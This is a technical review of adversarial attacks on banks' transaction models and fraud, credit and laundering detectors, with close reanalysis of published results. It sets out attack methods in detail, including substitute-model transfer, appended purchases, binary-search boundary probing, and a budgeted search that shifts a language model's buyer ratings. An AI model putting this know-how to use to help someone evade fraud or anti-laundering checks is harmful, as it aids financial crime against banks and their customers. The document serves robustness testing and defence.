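| Version of the data | Graph neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Edited without feedback | 0.538 | 0.401 |
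| Edited after training on a detector's scores | 0.512 | 0.328 |

Without feedback, the language model's edits made laundering harder for the graph network to find but slightly easier for XGBoost. With feedback, they made it harder for both. The edits also transferred between types of detector. When the feedback came from boosted trees, the graph network's average precision fell to 0.430.

Chen and colleagues were building a harder benchmark, and they appear to have trained the detectors on each version of the data. If so, the figures measure how hard it is to learn to detect the edited laundering, not how often it would evade a detector already in use. Making the edits would also require control of many accounts at once, while a borrower has only one.

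Still, the result fits the pattern in the transaction studies, where a language model supplies the candidates and the classifier's score largely determines which are chosen. A test on customer histories would need to separate the effect of the language model from the effect of the score. It could compare a chat model's suggestions with samples from a transaction language model and with codes drawn at random in proportion to their frequency, using the same number of classifier runs for each method.

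## Why one or two records can change a decision

Every attack described so far exploits the fact that a bank's decision changes as soon as the score crosses a threshold. If an applicant's score is already close to the threshold, a small change is enough to alter the decision. How much one record can change the score depends on the spacing of the embeddings and on how the model combines the records in a history.

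### The flip condition

The calculation is simplest in log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the number that the model computes before turning it into a probability p. Let t be the bank's threshold, and let δ₁, …, δ_k be the changes in z caused by k new records. A refusal becomes a loan when

−(δ₁ + … + δ_k) > z − ln(t/(1 − t))

The right-hand side is the applicant's margin, or distance from the threshold. If an applicant has a default probability of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the margin is 0.405. Two records that each lower the log-odds by 0.25 bring z down to −0.095 and the probability to 0.476, so the bank grants the loan. For an applicant who starts at 0.95, the same two records lower the probability only to 0.92, so the bank still refuses the loan.

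| Starting probability | Margin at t = 0.50 | Probability after two records | Decision | Records needed to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.476 | Grant | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.708 | Refuse | 6 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 0.920 | Refuse | 12 |

Two records of this strength reverse the decision for every refused applicant whose score is below about 0.62 and for no one above that. An attack's success rate therefore depends on how many applicants are near the threshold as well as on how good the attack is. Fursov and colleagues found their attacks most effective on borderline decisions, as the condition predicts. If testers report the change in log-odds per record, a bank with a different threshold can work out its own exposure.

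The changes add up exactly only if the tester measures each one with the earlier records in place. Two records that each lower z by 0.25 on their own may together lower it by more or less than 0.50.

With more than two classes, the margin is the log-odds of the predicted class against the runner-up. Suppose a model gives four age groups probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The margin is ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13, so a very small shift in the model's scores changes the prediction. Narrow margins are probably common in the Age 1 data, where the 2021 models picked the correct one of four age groups only about 55% of the time. A high attack success rate on Age 1 is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would perform against a credit model that is confident about most applicants.

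### How far one token swap can move the score

The effect of replacing one token has an upper bound. Let e be the embedding of the old token and e′ that of the new one. Let G be the greatest length of the gradient of z anywhere on the straight line between them, and let D be the largest distance between any two rows of the embedding table. Then

|z(e′) − z(e)| ≤ G · ‖e′ − e‖ ≤ G · D

The invented borrower from earlier sections has a score of 0.40 at a bank with a threshold of 0.35, a margin of 0.21 in z. In embedding space, the placeholder grocery purchase is 0.5 from cash machine and 1.41 from casino. If the gradient's length never exceeds 1, swapping the purchase for cash machine can change z by at most 0.5, and swapping it for casino by at most 1.41. Both limits exceed the margin, so either swap could be enough to change the decision. The cash withdrawal lowered z by 0.30, and the casino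 payment raised it by 0.41. The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, and a large bound does not prove that any available token reaches it.

Embedding tables usually have many more than two dimensions, which makes the distances larger. Suppose each embedding has 32 numbers, all independent with a standard deviation of 1. Two rows are then typically √(2 × 32) = 8 apart. A gradient step that changes every number by 0.1 moves an embedding only 0.1 × √32, or about 0.57. Swapping one ordinary token for another moves it about 14 times as far, but counts as a single edit.

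Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, prove a related bound for a one-layer transformer that reads text. Their attacker leaves the text alone and changes only how it is cut into tokens, for example by splitting "revolution" into four pieces. The bound on the change in output is

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here W is the embedding matrix, d is the number of dimensions, C₁C₂ reflects the sensitivity of the attention block, and k is the number of token edits. The √k appears because moving k embeddings by at most D each moves the whole input by at most √k · D. Four edits therefore allow only twice as much change as one.

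Adversarial splitting cut a small Llama model's accuracy on questions about the letters in words from 94% to 6.1%. The attack on transactions is different because it changes the contents of the records, and the constants in the formula would have to be remeasured for a payment model.

### What one record does to different models

A GRU updates each number in its running summary by the rule

h_new = (1 − u) · h_old + u · c

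where c is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and u, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to overwrite. The network computes both from the new record and the old summary. If h_old is 0.60, c is −0.80 and u is 0.90, the new value is −0.66. One record has almost completely replaced what 86 earlier ones built up.

A model that averages the vectors for all records is much less exposed to a single added record. Suppose a sequence has 86 records, the mean length in Age 1, and their vectors average 0.60 in some coordinate. Adding a record whose vector has −0.66 there lowers the average only to 0.586.

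| Summary of the history | Before | After one new record | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state of a GRU | 0.60 | −0.66 | −1.26 |
| Average over 86 records | 0.60 | 0.586 | −0.014 |
| Total spent at casinos | 0 | 12.00 | +12.00 |

The average moves 87 times less than the recurrent state, but this overstates its protection because averages also differ less between customers than single records do. If the records were independent, the spread of the averages would be about nine times smaller. Training could compensate with classifier weights about nine times larger, which would shrink the advantage from 87-fold to roughly nine-fold. The calculation also assumes that the new record leaves the other vectors unchanged, which is false for a transformer or a network that reads the history in both directions.

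Other ways of combining records offer less protection. A model that keeps the maximum of each coordinate responds fully to one record with an extreme value, however long the history is. Attention gives each record a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If 86 records score 0 and a new one scores 5, the new record gets 63% of the total weight.

The last row of the table describes a feature that a boosted-tree model might use. If a tree splits customers by whether they have ever paid a casino, a single payment of 12.00 moves this customer to a different branch. If a neural network uses the logarithm of 1 plus the total, the same payment raises that value from 0 to 2.56. Adding the payment to a grocery total of 2,000 raises the logarithm by only 0.006. A first purchase under an MCC can therefore have a large effect even when the amount is small, so a test should report first purchases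 separately from repeat ones.

On the churn data, Fursov and colleagues found that predictions for longer histories were harder to flip, and that flipping them took more changed records. This fits the idea that each record matters less in a long history. But the model may also make more confident predictions for customers with long histories, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Even in the credit-default data, where histories have a mean length of 268 records, appending six records changed more than half of the predictions.

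### Whether the last records count most

Some attacks on recurrent networks worked even when the substitute model was a convolutional network. Fursov and colleagues conjectured that recurrent models weight the end of a history more heavily, which would make appended records especially powerful. They did not isolate the effect of position, because their append and replacement attacks also differ in the number of edits and in whether the history gets longer. A proper test would make the same replacement at every position and compare the changes in log-odds.

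Their GRU was also bidirectional, with one half reading from the oldest record to the newest and the other half reading in reverse. If the classifier uses only the final state of each half, it should favour the records each half reads last, which are at opposite ends of the history.

Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, found such a pattern in bidirectional LSTMs that classify text. They trained models on film reviews padded with random Wikipedia sentences, so that two thirds of each text was irrelevant, and varied the position of the review within the text. Some models used only the final states, and others pooled the states from every position using an average, a maximum or attention. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on 10,000 reviews, where guessing would score about 50.

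| Model | Review alone | Review in the middle | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states only | 86.6 | 50.3 | 85.9 |
| Average | 87.1 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Maximum | 87.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Attention | 89.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 |

Without pooling, the network learned nothing from a review in the middle of the text. Maini and colleagues also replaced short runs of words with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The unpooled network depended mostly on words at the two ends, even in texts of 50 to 60 words, while the pooled networks showed little positional bias. The researchers trace the problem to the start of training, when almost no gradient reaches the middle of a long text. The network can fit its training data from the ends alone before it learns to carry information further.

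When the irrelevant sentences appeared only at test time, accuracy fell sharply for both the average-pooling model and the model without pooling, and less for the others. A model that averages may withstand one damaging record but still lose accuracy when many irrelevant records dilute the average.

Models that read in only one direction can be strongly biased towards the end of their input. *Mamba*, an architecture used for images and text, carries a running summary forward like a recurrent network. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), random noise in the last 32 of 1,024 image tokens cut a Mamba classifier's accuracy by 81.24%, compared with 2.30% for noise in the first 32. A transformer was about equally vulnerable to targeted attacks at either end.

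The best evidence for fraud detection comes from *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), a study of a GRU that detects account takeovers. The study used about 20 million real logins, payments and changes to account settings. The researchers replaced different combinations of events with average ones and used the resulting scores to estimate how much each event contributed. The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The four before it each contributed less, and events more than about five back added almost nothing on average, although some sequences had important events as far back as 20.

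The 41% may be too high as a general figure. Bento and colleagues explained only the first alert in each sequence, and a first alert often occurs because the latest event has just pushed the score over the threshold. In one of their individual cases, however, a sequence of 286 events with a fraud score of 0.84, the latest payment contributed only 0.001. A change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the payment just before the latest one contributed 0.24. The model had already detected the takeover, so changing only the final payment would probably have made little difference.

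The transaction attacks provide mixed support for the conjecture that append attacks succeed because models are sensitive to the end of the history. On Age 1, Fursov and colleagues used a GRU as the substitute and attacked two kinds of target. Appending four gradient-chosen records left 47% of predictions unchanged when the target was another GRU, but only 2% when it was a convolutional network. Under the conjecture, the GRU target should have been more vulnerable. Convolutional networks for sequences often keep only the strongest response of each pattern detector, which would let one appended record dominate regardless of its position.

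The credit-default competition run by Zaytsev and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that a GRU's score depends mainly on the newest records. Their baseline attack took the last ten records of the customer with the most extreme score in each class and added them to the histories of customers in the other class. If it did, these customers' scores should have moved much of the way towards the extreme score. The model still had a ROC AUC of about 0.69, whereas the targeted attacks described earlier lowered it to below 0.40 with about as many changes.

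Some designs are therefore biased towards recent records, but this bias doesn't reliably explain why append attacks succeed. A tester can check whether it does for a particular model by measuring how much changes at each position affect the output.

### One appended record and the amount limit

The clearest case of a single record changing decisions is the 2021 amount-limit experiment by Fursov and colleagues, who used gradients to choose one record to append to each Age 1 history. The table gives the result for each limit, with adversarial accuracy read as the share of predictions that did not change.

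| Amount limit | Adversarial accuracy | Mean fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

On that reading, one record changed between 80% and 99% of predictions. The attack gets weaker as the limit rises from 300 to 1,000, then stronger up to 5,000, then slightly weaker again at 100,000. With 1,000 histories per test, the random selection of customers would normally shift these figures by only one or two percentage points, so it does not explain the difference between 0.09 and 0.20. The attack also picks the amount and the starting record at random, which might explain it. Repeating each test several times would show how much of the pattern is noise.

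The amount-limit results come with no statement of whether the attack had access to the target model. In the main experiments on Age 1, with GRUs as both target and substitute, four appended records left an adversarial accuracy of 0.47, or 0.00 with full access to the target. One record is unlikely to do so much better than four under the same conditions, so the amount-limit results look like white-box results. They also resemble the result of the transfer attack on the convolutional network, which left an accuracy of 0.02. They do not show what an outsider could do to a bank's model with one purchase.

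The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes transaction models in general as highly sensitive to a few altered records, but its evidence comes from the same 2021 study.

### Buying a different expertise rating

The June 2026 test of πCreds measures how much an attacker can change on a small budget when they must pay for every new record. Breckenridge and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general language model, to use real Amazon histories to rate each buyer's familiarity with electronics from 1 to 10. They told the model to consider the number and variety of electronics purchases, the spending pattern and how technical the products were.

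Each history had 20 purchases with an average total of about $550. The system ignored purchases under $10 so that an attacker couldn't flood the model with tiny ones. A $20 budget therefore allowed at most two purchases that counted, and a $100 budget at most ten. The attacker could only append purchases, but had full access to the model because its parameters are public in this system.

The search worked as follows:

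1. Choose a pool of promising products. The researchers used cheap electronics, products with dollar amounts in their titles, and products whose titles contained electronics keywords although the dataset put them in another category.
2. Fix the number of purchases to add, and fill every place with the cheapest product in the pool.
3. Pick one place at random and list the products that would fit the budget there.
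4. Try ten of them at random. Keep a replacement if it makes the model assign a lower probability to the correct rating.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 100 times, stopping early after 30 rounds without improvement.

Suppose the budget is $30 and the current additions are two products at $10 each. The replacement for either one can cost up to $20, because the other still uses $10 of the budget. The search needs only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, not gradients, and it tries only sets of purchases that the attacker can afford.

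The researchers ran the attack on 100 histories. For each one, they measured how far the rating was from the closest of three ratings that leading language models gave the same altered history.

| Budget | Mean deviation from the reference (points) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.45 |
| $20 | 1.24 |
| $100 | 1.75 |

The first $20 added 0.79 points of error, and the next $80 added only 0.51. Adding a single purchase was generally more effective than adding several. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that either the effect saturates or their search works poorly for longer additions. The budget may also matter, since a single purchase can use all of it, while adding several means splitting it between them. An exhaustive search over pairs of products from a small pool would help distinguish these explanations.

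The deviation doesn't show whether a rating rose or fell, so the figures don't show how many buyers obtained a higher rating. Suppose a review site accepts people rated 7 or above. A buyer rated 6 needs a one-point increase, and a one-point error downwards doesn't help them. The flip condition applies here too, but the published averages don't include the margins or signed changes needed to use it.

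The reference ratings are uncertain, but the search was simple, and Breckenridge and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what a determined buyer could achieve. As defences, they suggest ignoring recent purchases, which would force an attacker to plan ahead, or combining the ratings of several models, but they tested neither.

For comparison, they also let an attacker insert arbitrary text into the history, which moved the rating as far as the attacker wanted at no cost. A bank model that receives only codes, amounts and dates has no field for such text. Nubank's nuFormer does read payment descriptions, so anyone testing such a model should establish who can write these descriptions and what they may contain.

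## White-box attacks compared with attacks through a substitute model

An attack that uses gradients to choose purchases must compute those gradients on a model, which can be the bank's own or a substitute. An attack that samples purchases from a transaction language model also needs a classifier, bank's or substitute, to pick the most damaging sample. The attacker's access to the target model is therefore separate from the method used to propose records, although the label "black-box" is often used without distinguishing the two.

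The credit-default results of Fursov and colleagues allow a comparison on both questions. Each attack below targeted a GRU and appended six records to the history. The figures are the share of the GRU's predictions that changed, assuming that adversarial accuracy measures agreement with the original predictions.

| How the attack proposes records | Attacker has the target | Attacker has a substitute |
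|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Concat FGSM) | 86% | 56% |
| Transaction language model (Concat Sampling Fool) | 20% | 27% |

The gradient attack was 30 percentage points less effective when it used a substitute model instead of the target model, but it was still the most effective attack. The language-model attack did slightly better with the substitute, which is odd because access to the target shouldn't make an attack less effective.

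### How much the substitute had in common with the target

Fursov and colleagues used four datasets from three financial institutions. They split each dataset 65/35 between the target and substitute models, then attacked 1,000 histories from the test set. For results near 0.5, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way.

| Dataset | Customers | Accuracy of target GRU | Accuracy of substitute GRU |
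|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 29,973 | 0.562 | 0.548 |
| Age 2 | 6,886 | 0.663 | 0.675 |
| Churn | 5,000 | 0.672 | 0.644 |
| Credit default | 332,216 | 0.862 | 0.833 |

This design favours the attacker. The substitute's training data came from the same bank as the target's and included the correct labels, so the credit attacker knew which of the bank's customers had defaulted. By the customer counts above, that means about 116,000 people. That count may be wrong, because the paper lists only 3.1 million transactions for this dataset, about nine per customer, but gives a mean history length of 268. In the main experiment, both models were also GRUs that read the same merchant codes and amount bins.

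The two training shares add up to 100%, so the test histories must have come from one or both of them, but the paper doesn't explain how. Fursov and colleagues chose the attack settings by grid search. If the search used the target's responses, it gave the attacker information that an outsider would not have.

Real attackers would struggle to get such data. Carminati and colleagues, whose attack on bank transfers also needs a substitute model, consider a bank dataset the hardest requirement to meet. *FRAUD-RLA* makes the same point about card fraud, where the attacker would need examples labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, could reduce that need. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* combines this method with a transfer attack to test card-fraud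 models.

The design puts the attacker at a disadvantage in one respect, because it allows only one substitute model and no feedback from the target. Someone with the same data could train several substitutes and keep only the changes that fool all of them.

### Which attacks lose most without the target

The next table gives adversarial accuracy for GRU targets, first when the attack uses the target itself and then when it uses a GRU substitute. The mean number of edits is in brackets.

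| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Churn | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00 (2.5) → 0.49 (1.8) | 0.01 (2.4) → 0.21 (3.5) | 0.09 (6.5) → 0.47 (8.7) | 0.02 (8.4) → 0.67 (8.4) |
| LM FGSM | 0.01 (2.7) → 0.50 (1.8) | 0.03 (2.1) → 0.20 (3.5) | 0.11 (6.4) → 0.44 (8.8) | 0.04 (7.8) → 0.67 (7.8) |
| Concat FGSM | 0.00 (4) → 0.47 (4) | 0.05 (4) → 0.19 (4) | 0.35 (4) → 0.46 (4) | 0.14 (6) → 0.44 (6) |
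| Sampling Fool | 0.07 (13.2) → 0.45 (12.9) | 0.22 (4.8) → 0.29 (5.2) | 0.50 (14.4) → 0.69 (14.8) | 0.79 (5.7) → 0.78 (5.7) |
| Concat Sampling Fool | 0.23 (2) → 0.49 (2) | 0.15 (2) → 0.25 (2) | 0.53 (2) → 0.62 (2) | 0.80 (6) → 0.73 (6) |

FGSM, which replaces existing records, weakens most when the attacker has only a substitute model. Its adversarial accuracy (the target model's accuracy on the altered sequences) rises by an average of 43 percentage points across the four datasets, compared with 26 for Concat FGSM, 16 for Sampling Fool and 10 for Concat Sampling Fool. LM FGSM weakens almost as much as FGSM, so screening out implausible records does little to help an attack transfer.

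Sampling Fool also depends on access to the target model, and on Age 1 it lost 38 points when it used a substitute instead. The attacks that lost the most did not end up the weakest. On churn and credit default, FGSM through a substitute still changed more predictions than Sampling Fool.

On Age 1, all five attacks scored between 0.45 and 0.50 when made through a substitute model, although their white-box scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. This may be because the margins between age groups are so narrow that almost any change moves about half of these customers into a different predicted group. Random edits of the same size would test this, but the main results include no such control.

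A likely reason why gradient attacks lose so much is that they exploit the details of one model. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* attributes transfer to the alignment of different models' decision boundaries, but the alignment is only partial. Suppose that, across all possible new records, the effects on the two models' log-odds have the same spread, an average of zero and a correlation of ρ. If a record changes the substitute's log-odds by d, the best linear prediction of its effect on the target is

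expected change in the target = ρ · d

The invented borrower needs to lower the log-odds by 0.21 to get the loan. A cash withdrawal that lowers them by 0.30 on the substitute would be enough if the target responded in the same way. With ρ = 0.5, the expected change on the target is only 0.15, which leaves the default score at 0.36, just above the bank's threshold of 0.35. An attack that stops as soon as the substitute changes its decision will often fall short in this way. A tester would need a change of at least 0.42 on the substitute before expecting the target to approve the loan.

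The correlation between the substitute's and the target's responses may well differ between attack methods. A language model mostly proposes common purchases, which the substitute and the target have both seen many times in training, so their responses probably agree fairly well. A gradient search can pick a rare code whose embedding lies in a useful direction in one model but not in the other.

On credit default, the language-model attack Concat Sampling Fool lowered the target model's confidence by an average of 0.22 when it had access to that model, and by only 0.05 when it used a substitute. Access therefore moved the scores further, although fewer of them crossed the threshold than with the substitute.

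The edit counts are evidence for another possible explanation. On credit default, the mean counts for the three replacement attacks are identical to two decimal places in the white-box and transfer results (8.43, 7.76 and 5.74), while on the other datasets they all differ. Fursov and colleagues may have built one set of altered histories and scored it on two models. If so, the white-box column for credit default could describe the substitute's vulnerability instead of the target's, and the two models may simply have different numbers of customers near the threshold. This is worth checking in the released code before relying on the fall from 98% to 33% for FGSM.

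### Do two edits fool a model 80% of the time?

Fursov and colleagues claim that changing no more than two tokens on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. In the main transfer experiment, eight results average two edits or fewer.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean edit count | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 2 | Sequential Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 88% |
| Age 2 | Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 75% |
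| Age 1 | Sequential Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 55% |
| Age 1 | Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 51% |
| Age 1 | FGSM | 1.79 | 51% |
| Age 1 | LM FGSM | 1.78 | 50% |
| Churn | Sequential Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 45% |
| Churn | Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 38% |

Only one of the eight supports the claim. No attack on credit default used so few edits, and the best result there was 56% with six edits.

The claimed figure of 0.8 is closer to the white-box results for age groups. Concat Sampling Fool changed 85% of predictions on Age 2 with two records, and FGSM changed at least 99% on both age datasets with about two and a half. Another transfer attack, against a convolutional network on Age 1, changed more than 80% with two records. All these results are for models that sort customers into four age groups, and an attack succeeds if it moves a customer to any other group. The 0.8 figure doesn't apply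 to credit default, or to fraud, which the study didn't test.

### Substitutes with a different architecture

An outsider may not know what kind of network a bank uses, so Fursov and colleagues repeated the attacks with different kinds of network as substitute and target. They first used a convolutional network (CNN) as the substitute and an LSTM as the target, and then a GRU as the substitute and a CNN as the target. The table shows adversarial accuracy, with the mean edit count in brackets.

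| Substitute → target | Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Churn | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | FGSM | 0.48 (3.8) | 0.78 (8.9) | 0.30 (6.7) | 0.76 (13.9) |
| CNN → LSTM | LM FGSM | 0.45 (3.5) | 0.38 (3.4) | 0.55 (12.5) | Not reported |
| CNN → LSTM | Concat FGSM | 0.30 (4) | 0.80 (4) | 0.43 (4) | 0.64 (6) |
| CNN → LSTM | Sampling Fool | 0.45 (13.8) | 0.78 (14.9) | 0.46 (12.2) | 0.84 (6.3) |
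| CNN → LSTM | Concat Sampling Fool | 0.40 (2) | 0.82 (2) | 0.50 (2) | 0.65 (6) |
| GRU → CNN | FGSM | 0.51 (1.7) | Not reported | 0.50 (8.7) | 0.67 (8.7) |
| GRU → CNN | Concat FGSM | 0.02 (4) | Not reported | 0.53 (4) | 0.50 (6) |
| GRU → CNN | Sampling Fool | 0.48 (12.8) | Not reported | 0.67 (14.7) | 0.83 (6.2) |
| GRU → CNN | Concat Sampling Fool | 0.09 (2) | Not reported | 0.63 (2) | 0.67 (6) |

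The LSTM results only partly support Fursov and colleagues' conclusion that attacks get markedly worse when the substitute and target are different kinds of model. Attacks did get markedly worse on Age 2, where Concat FGSM changed 81% of a GRU's predictions but only 20% of the LSTM's. On Age 1, however, every attack changed at least as many predictions as it did when both models were GRUs, and on churn, four of the five changed more. On credit default, three of the four attacks did worse and Concat Sampling Fool did better.

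These comparisons also change both the target and the substitute. Without an attack from one LSTM to another, they cannot separate the effect of mismatched architectures from the LSTM's robustness.

On Age 2, the CNN substitute's accuracy was 0.674, close to the LSTM target's 0.668 and almost identical to that of the GRU substitute that had worked so well against a GRU. Evidently, a substitute can predict customers' ages as well as the target does and still be a poor guide to the target's weaknesses, so its accuracy isn't good evidence that a transfer test is strong.

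Adversarial accuracy on Age 2 was 0.38 under LM FGSM and near 0.80 under the other four attacks. The language model's check may have steered LM FGSM towards tokens that had similar effects on both networks, but this would be surprising, because the check made little difference in the GRU experiments. LM FGSM's edit count is also almost the same as in the GRU experiment (3.37 and 3.45), while plain FGSM's rose from 3.46 to 8.90. The LM FGSM result may come from a different set-up and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

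Another figure for the same dataset looks like a misprint. Fursov and colleagues report that Concat Sampling Fool produced an average drop of −0.81 in the LSTM's confidence, which would mean that confidence rose by 0.81. With four classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.25, so confidence can't rise by more than 0.75. The intended value was probably −0.08, in line with the neighbouring results.

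Against the CNN on Age 1, both append attacks worked very well, but both replacement attacks did no better than against a GRU. Appending two records generated by a language model changed 91% of the CNN's predictions. On churn, the same attack changed only 37%, so convolutional networks aren't always this vulnerable to added records.

Such variation between pairs is a reason to test with several substitutes. The largest comparison of this kind, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), covers 60 detectors of faked images, each serving as a substitute for every other, which makes 3,540 pairs. Transfer was stronger when two detectors shared a base network or training data, but which of these mattered more depended on the attack. A low success rate from one substitute, or a low average over many, could hide weaknesses that another substitute exposed. The equivalent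 for a bank would be to report, for each customer, whether the changes from any substitute succeeded, along with each substitute's average success rate. The credit-default competition provides further evidence on transaction sequences, from many models built by different teams.

### Bank transfers and a substitute trained on older data

The evidence on fraud detection itself comes from models that take tables of features. Carminati and colleagues had two sets of transfers from one banking group, 548,833 from 2012–2013 and 470,801 from 2014–2015. They trained six detectors on the newer set and, for the black-box attack, a random forest on the older one as the substitute. This substitute differs more from its targets than the one in the 2021 sequence study does, because its training data come from a different period, it uses different features, and it is usually a different type of model.

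The attacker could choose the amount and time of each transfer. In one scenario, the attacker aimed to make five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims, or 1,600 transfers in all. The attacker screened each transfer with the substitute model before submitting it, and the bank flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores. Carminati and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different victims.

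| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds missed | Submitted transfers that got through, with the substitute | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack, with the substitute | Stolen with the substitute (€ million) | Stolen with full access (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | 68% | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 13% | 88% | 22% | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| XGBoost | 6% | 87% | 26% | 13.4 | 17.6 |
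| Logistic regression | 54% | 98% | 5% | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| Active learning | 10% | 84% | 36% | 11.8 | 6.6 |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75% | 26% | 11.7 | 5.3 |

The active-learning detector learns from analysts' feedback on the transactions it ranks as most suspicious. BankSealer is a system the bank was using.

With full access, the attacker checks each transfer on an exact copy of the detector, so every submitted transfer gets through, but the attacker has to abandon those that fail the check. Against the random forest, only 32% of the planned transfers passed this check, compared with 70% on the substitute. The attacker with full access stole slightly less from that bank but was never caught. For three of the detectors, full access brought in less money than the substitute did, so a test that reports only losses could make the better-informed attacker look weaker.

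Partial knowledge made little difference to the attacker's success. Against the random forest, 62% of submitted transfers got through for an attacker with only old data, 59% for one with the bank's actual training data, and 65% for one who knew how the bank computed its features. Carminati and colleagues give 60% as the bottom of their range, but some results in other scenarios were lower, down to 45% for the active-learning detector.

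The column for ordinary frauds is the baseline for the others. The random forest missed 4% of ordinary synthetic frauds and 62% of those the attacker selected, so the attack had a large effect. BankSealer missed 89% of ordinary frauds and 75% of the attacker's, which doesn't show that the attack achieved anything. The two tests used different frauds, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Carminati and colleagues note that BankSealer kept the bank analysts' settings, while they tuned the other detectors to the data.

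In an appendix to the same paper, Carminati and colleagues tested gradient-based attacks. They trained a neural network and a random forest on the same data and features, then altered known frauds by repeatedly changing the feature with the largest gradient in the network. This fooled the network 99.3% of the time, but the random forest only 16.1%. A second gradient method gave 98.2% and 16.1%. The drop in success between models is even larger than for FGSM on credit-default sequences, although these two models shared all their training data. The attack also changed aggregate features directly and by large amounts, so there may be no real money transfers that would produce the altered values.

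In a Politecnico di Milano thesis on fraud detectors, Biarese found a similar pattern for poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a detector learns from. Gradient methods were much less effective than methods that use only a model's decisions, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. Biarese's explanation is that the gradient methods used a less accurate substitute model than the other methods did. The 2021 results for Age 2 suggest that accuracy is at most part of the reason.

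### From logistic regression to a random forest

*Foe for Fraud* reports a transfer rate of 94% from a logistic regression to a random forest, which appears to contradict the 16.1% figure. The researchers trained both models to detect card fraud on the same 80% of CCFD, a public dataset that contains 492 frauds and is included in *FraudBench*. They applied FGSM to the frauds in the test set that the logistic regression had caught, which lowered its recall, the share of frauds it detects, from 0.92 to 0.56. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled the logistic regression, 34 also fooled the random forest.

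The 94% therefore applies only to frauds that had already fooled the first model. A fifth of 492 frauds is about 98, and the logistic regression caught about 90 of those. The attack is known to have fooled the random forest on 38% of these 90. Carminati and colleagues don't state any condition about fooling another model first when they define their 16.1% figure, so 38% is the closer comparison.

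The attack was also drastic, moving every feature by 2.2, including the 28 anonymised ones. In the published example, one of these goes from −0.15 to −2.35, while the amount falls only from 19.73 to 17.53. No one can tell what payment would have these features, or whether one could exist. A random step of the same size would have been a useful control, since the random forest may treat many unfamiliar points as legitimate.

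Even the white-box result is probably too low. Recall stopped falling at 0.56 however large the step became, which should not happen with logistic regression. The model computes z = w · x + b, so an FGSM step of size ε against a fraud changes z to

z* = z − ε · Σ|w_j|

A large enough ε must therefore bring every fraud below the threshold. Rounding most likely explains the plateau. The gradient of the loss for a fraud is (p − 1) · w, so when the computer rounds a very high fraud score to exactly p = 1, the gradient becomes zero and the attack makes no change. Computing the gradient of z instead of the loss would avoid this. If rounding was the cause, the 36 frauds that got past the logistic regression were the ones with less extreme scores, which were probably also easier to get past the random forest.

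### Attacks that query the target

An attacker who can query the target directly doesn't need a substitute. Square Attack, which sees only the target's scores, lowered the performance of the neural networks in *FraudBench* almost as much as the gradient-based CAPGD. PR-AUC on loan default was 0.121 under Square Attack and 0.105 under CAPGD, and on online fraud it was 0.109 and 0.075. These runs ignored the rules for valid records, so they don't measure what a real attacker could do. But they suggest that much of the advantage of white-box access comes from feedback on the actual target, and that unlimited access to scores can provide this feedback almost as well as gradients.

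Some attacks need only decisions. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, present one for tabular data:

1. Rank the features by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each contributes to the model's prediction.
2. Change the features, favouring the influential ones, until the decision changes.
3. Query the midpoint between the last record with the old decision and the first with the new one, and repeat on the half where the change occurs.
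4. Move the features back towards their original values as long as the decision stays changed.

Step 3 needs few queries because each one halves the range that contains the decision threshold. If a model rejects a loan of 10,000 and approves one of 6,000, five queries locate the threshold to within 125.

Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack on eight models that decide credit-card applications, a task that involves neither payment histories nor fraud. It succeeded between 95.7% and 100% of the time within ten iterations. The 100% was for a language model that had not been trained on the task and whose accuracy on unaltered inputs was only 53%. Against the other seven, the attack took an average of ten iterations, the maximum allowed. For comparison, the paper lists earlier black-box results of between 32% and 86% on credit-card approval.

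Ten iterations may require many more than ten queries, because estimating SHAP values normally takes many model evaluations and often uses the model's scores. Some of the changes counted as successes may also have altered the correct answer. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on a tic-tac-toe dataset and a balance-scale dataset, but moving a mark can change who has won, and changing a weight can tip the scale. Similarly, an application with a different income or debt may deserve a different decision.

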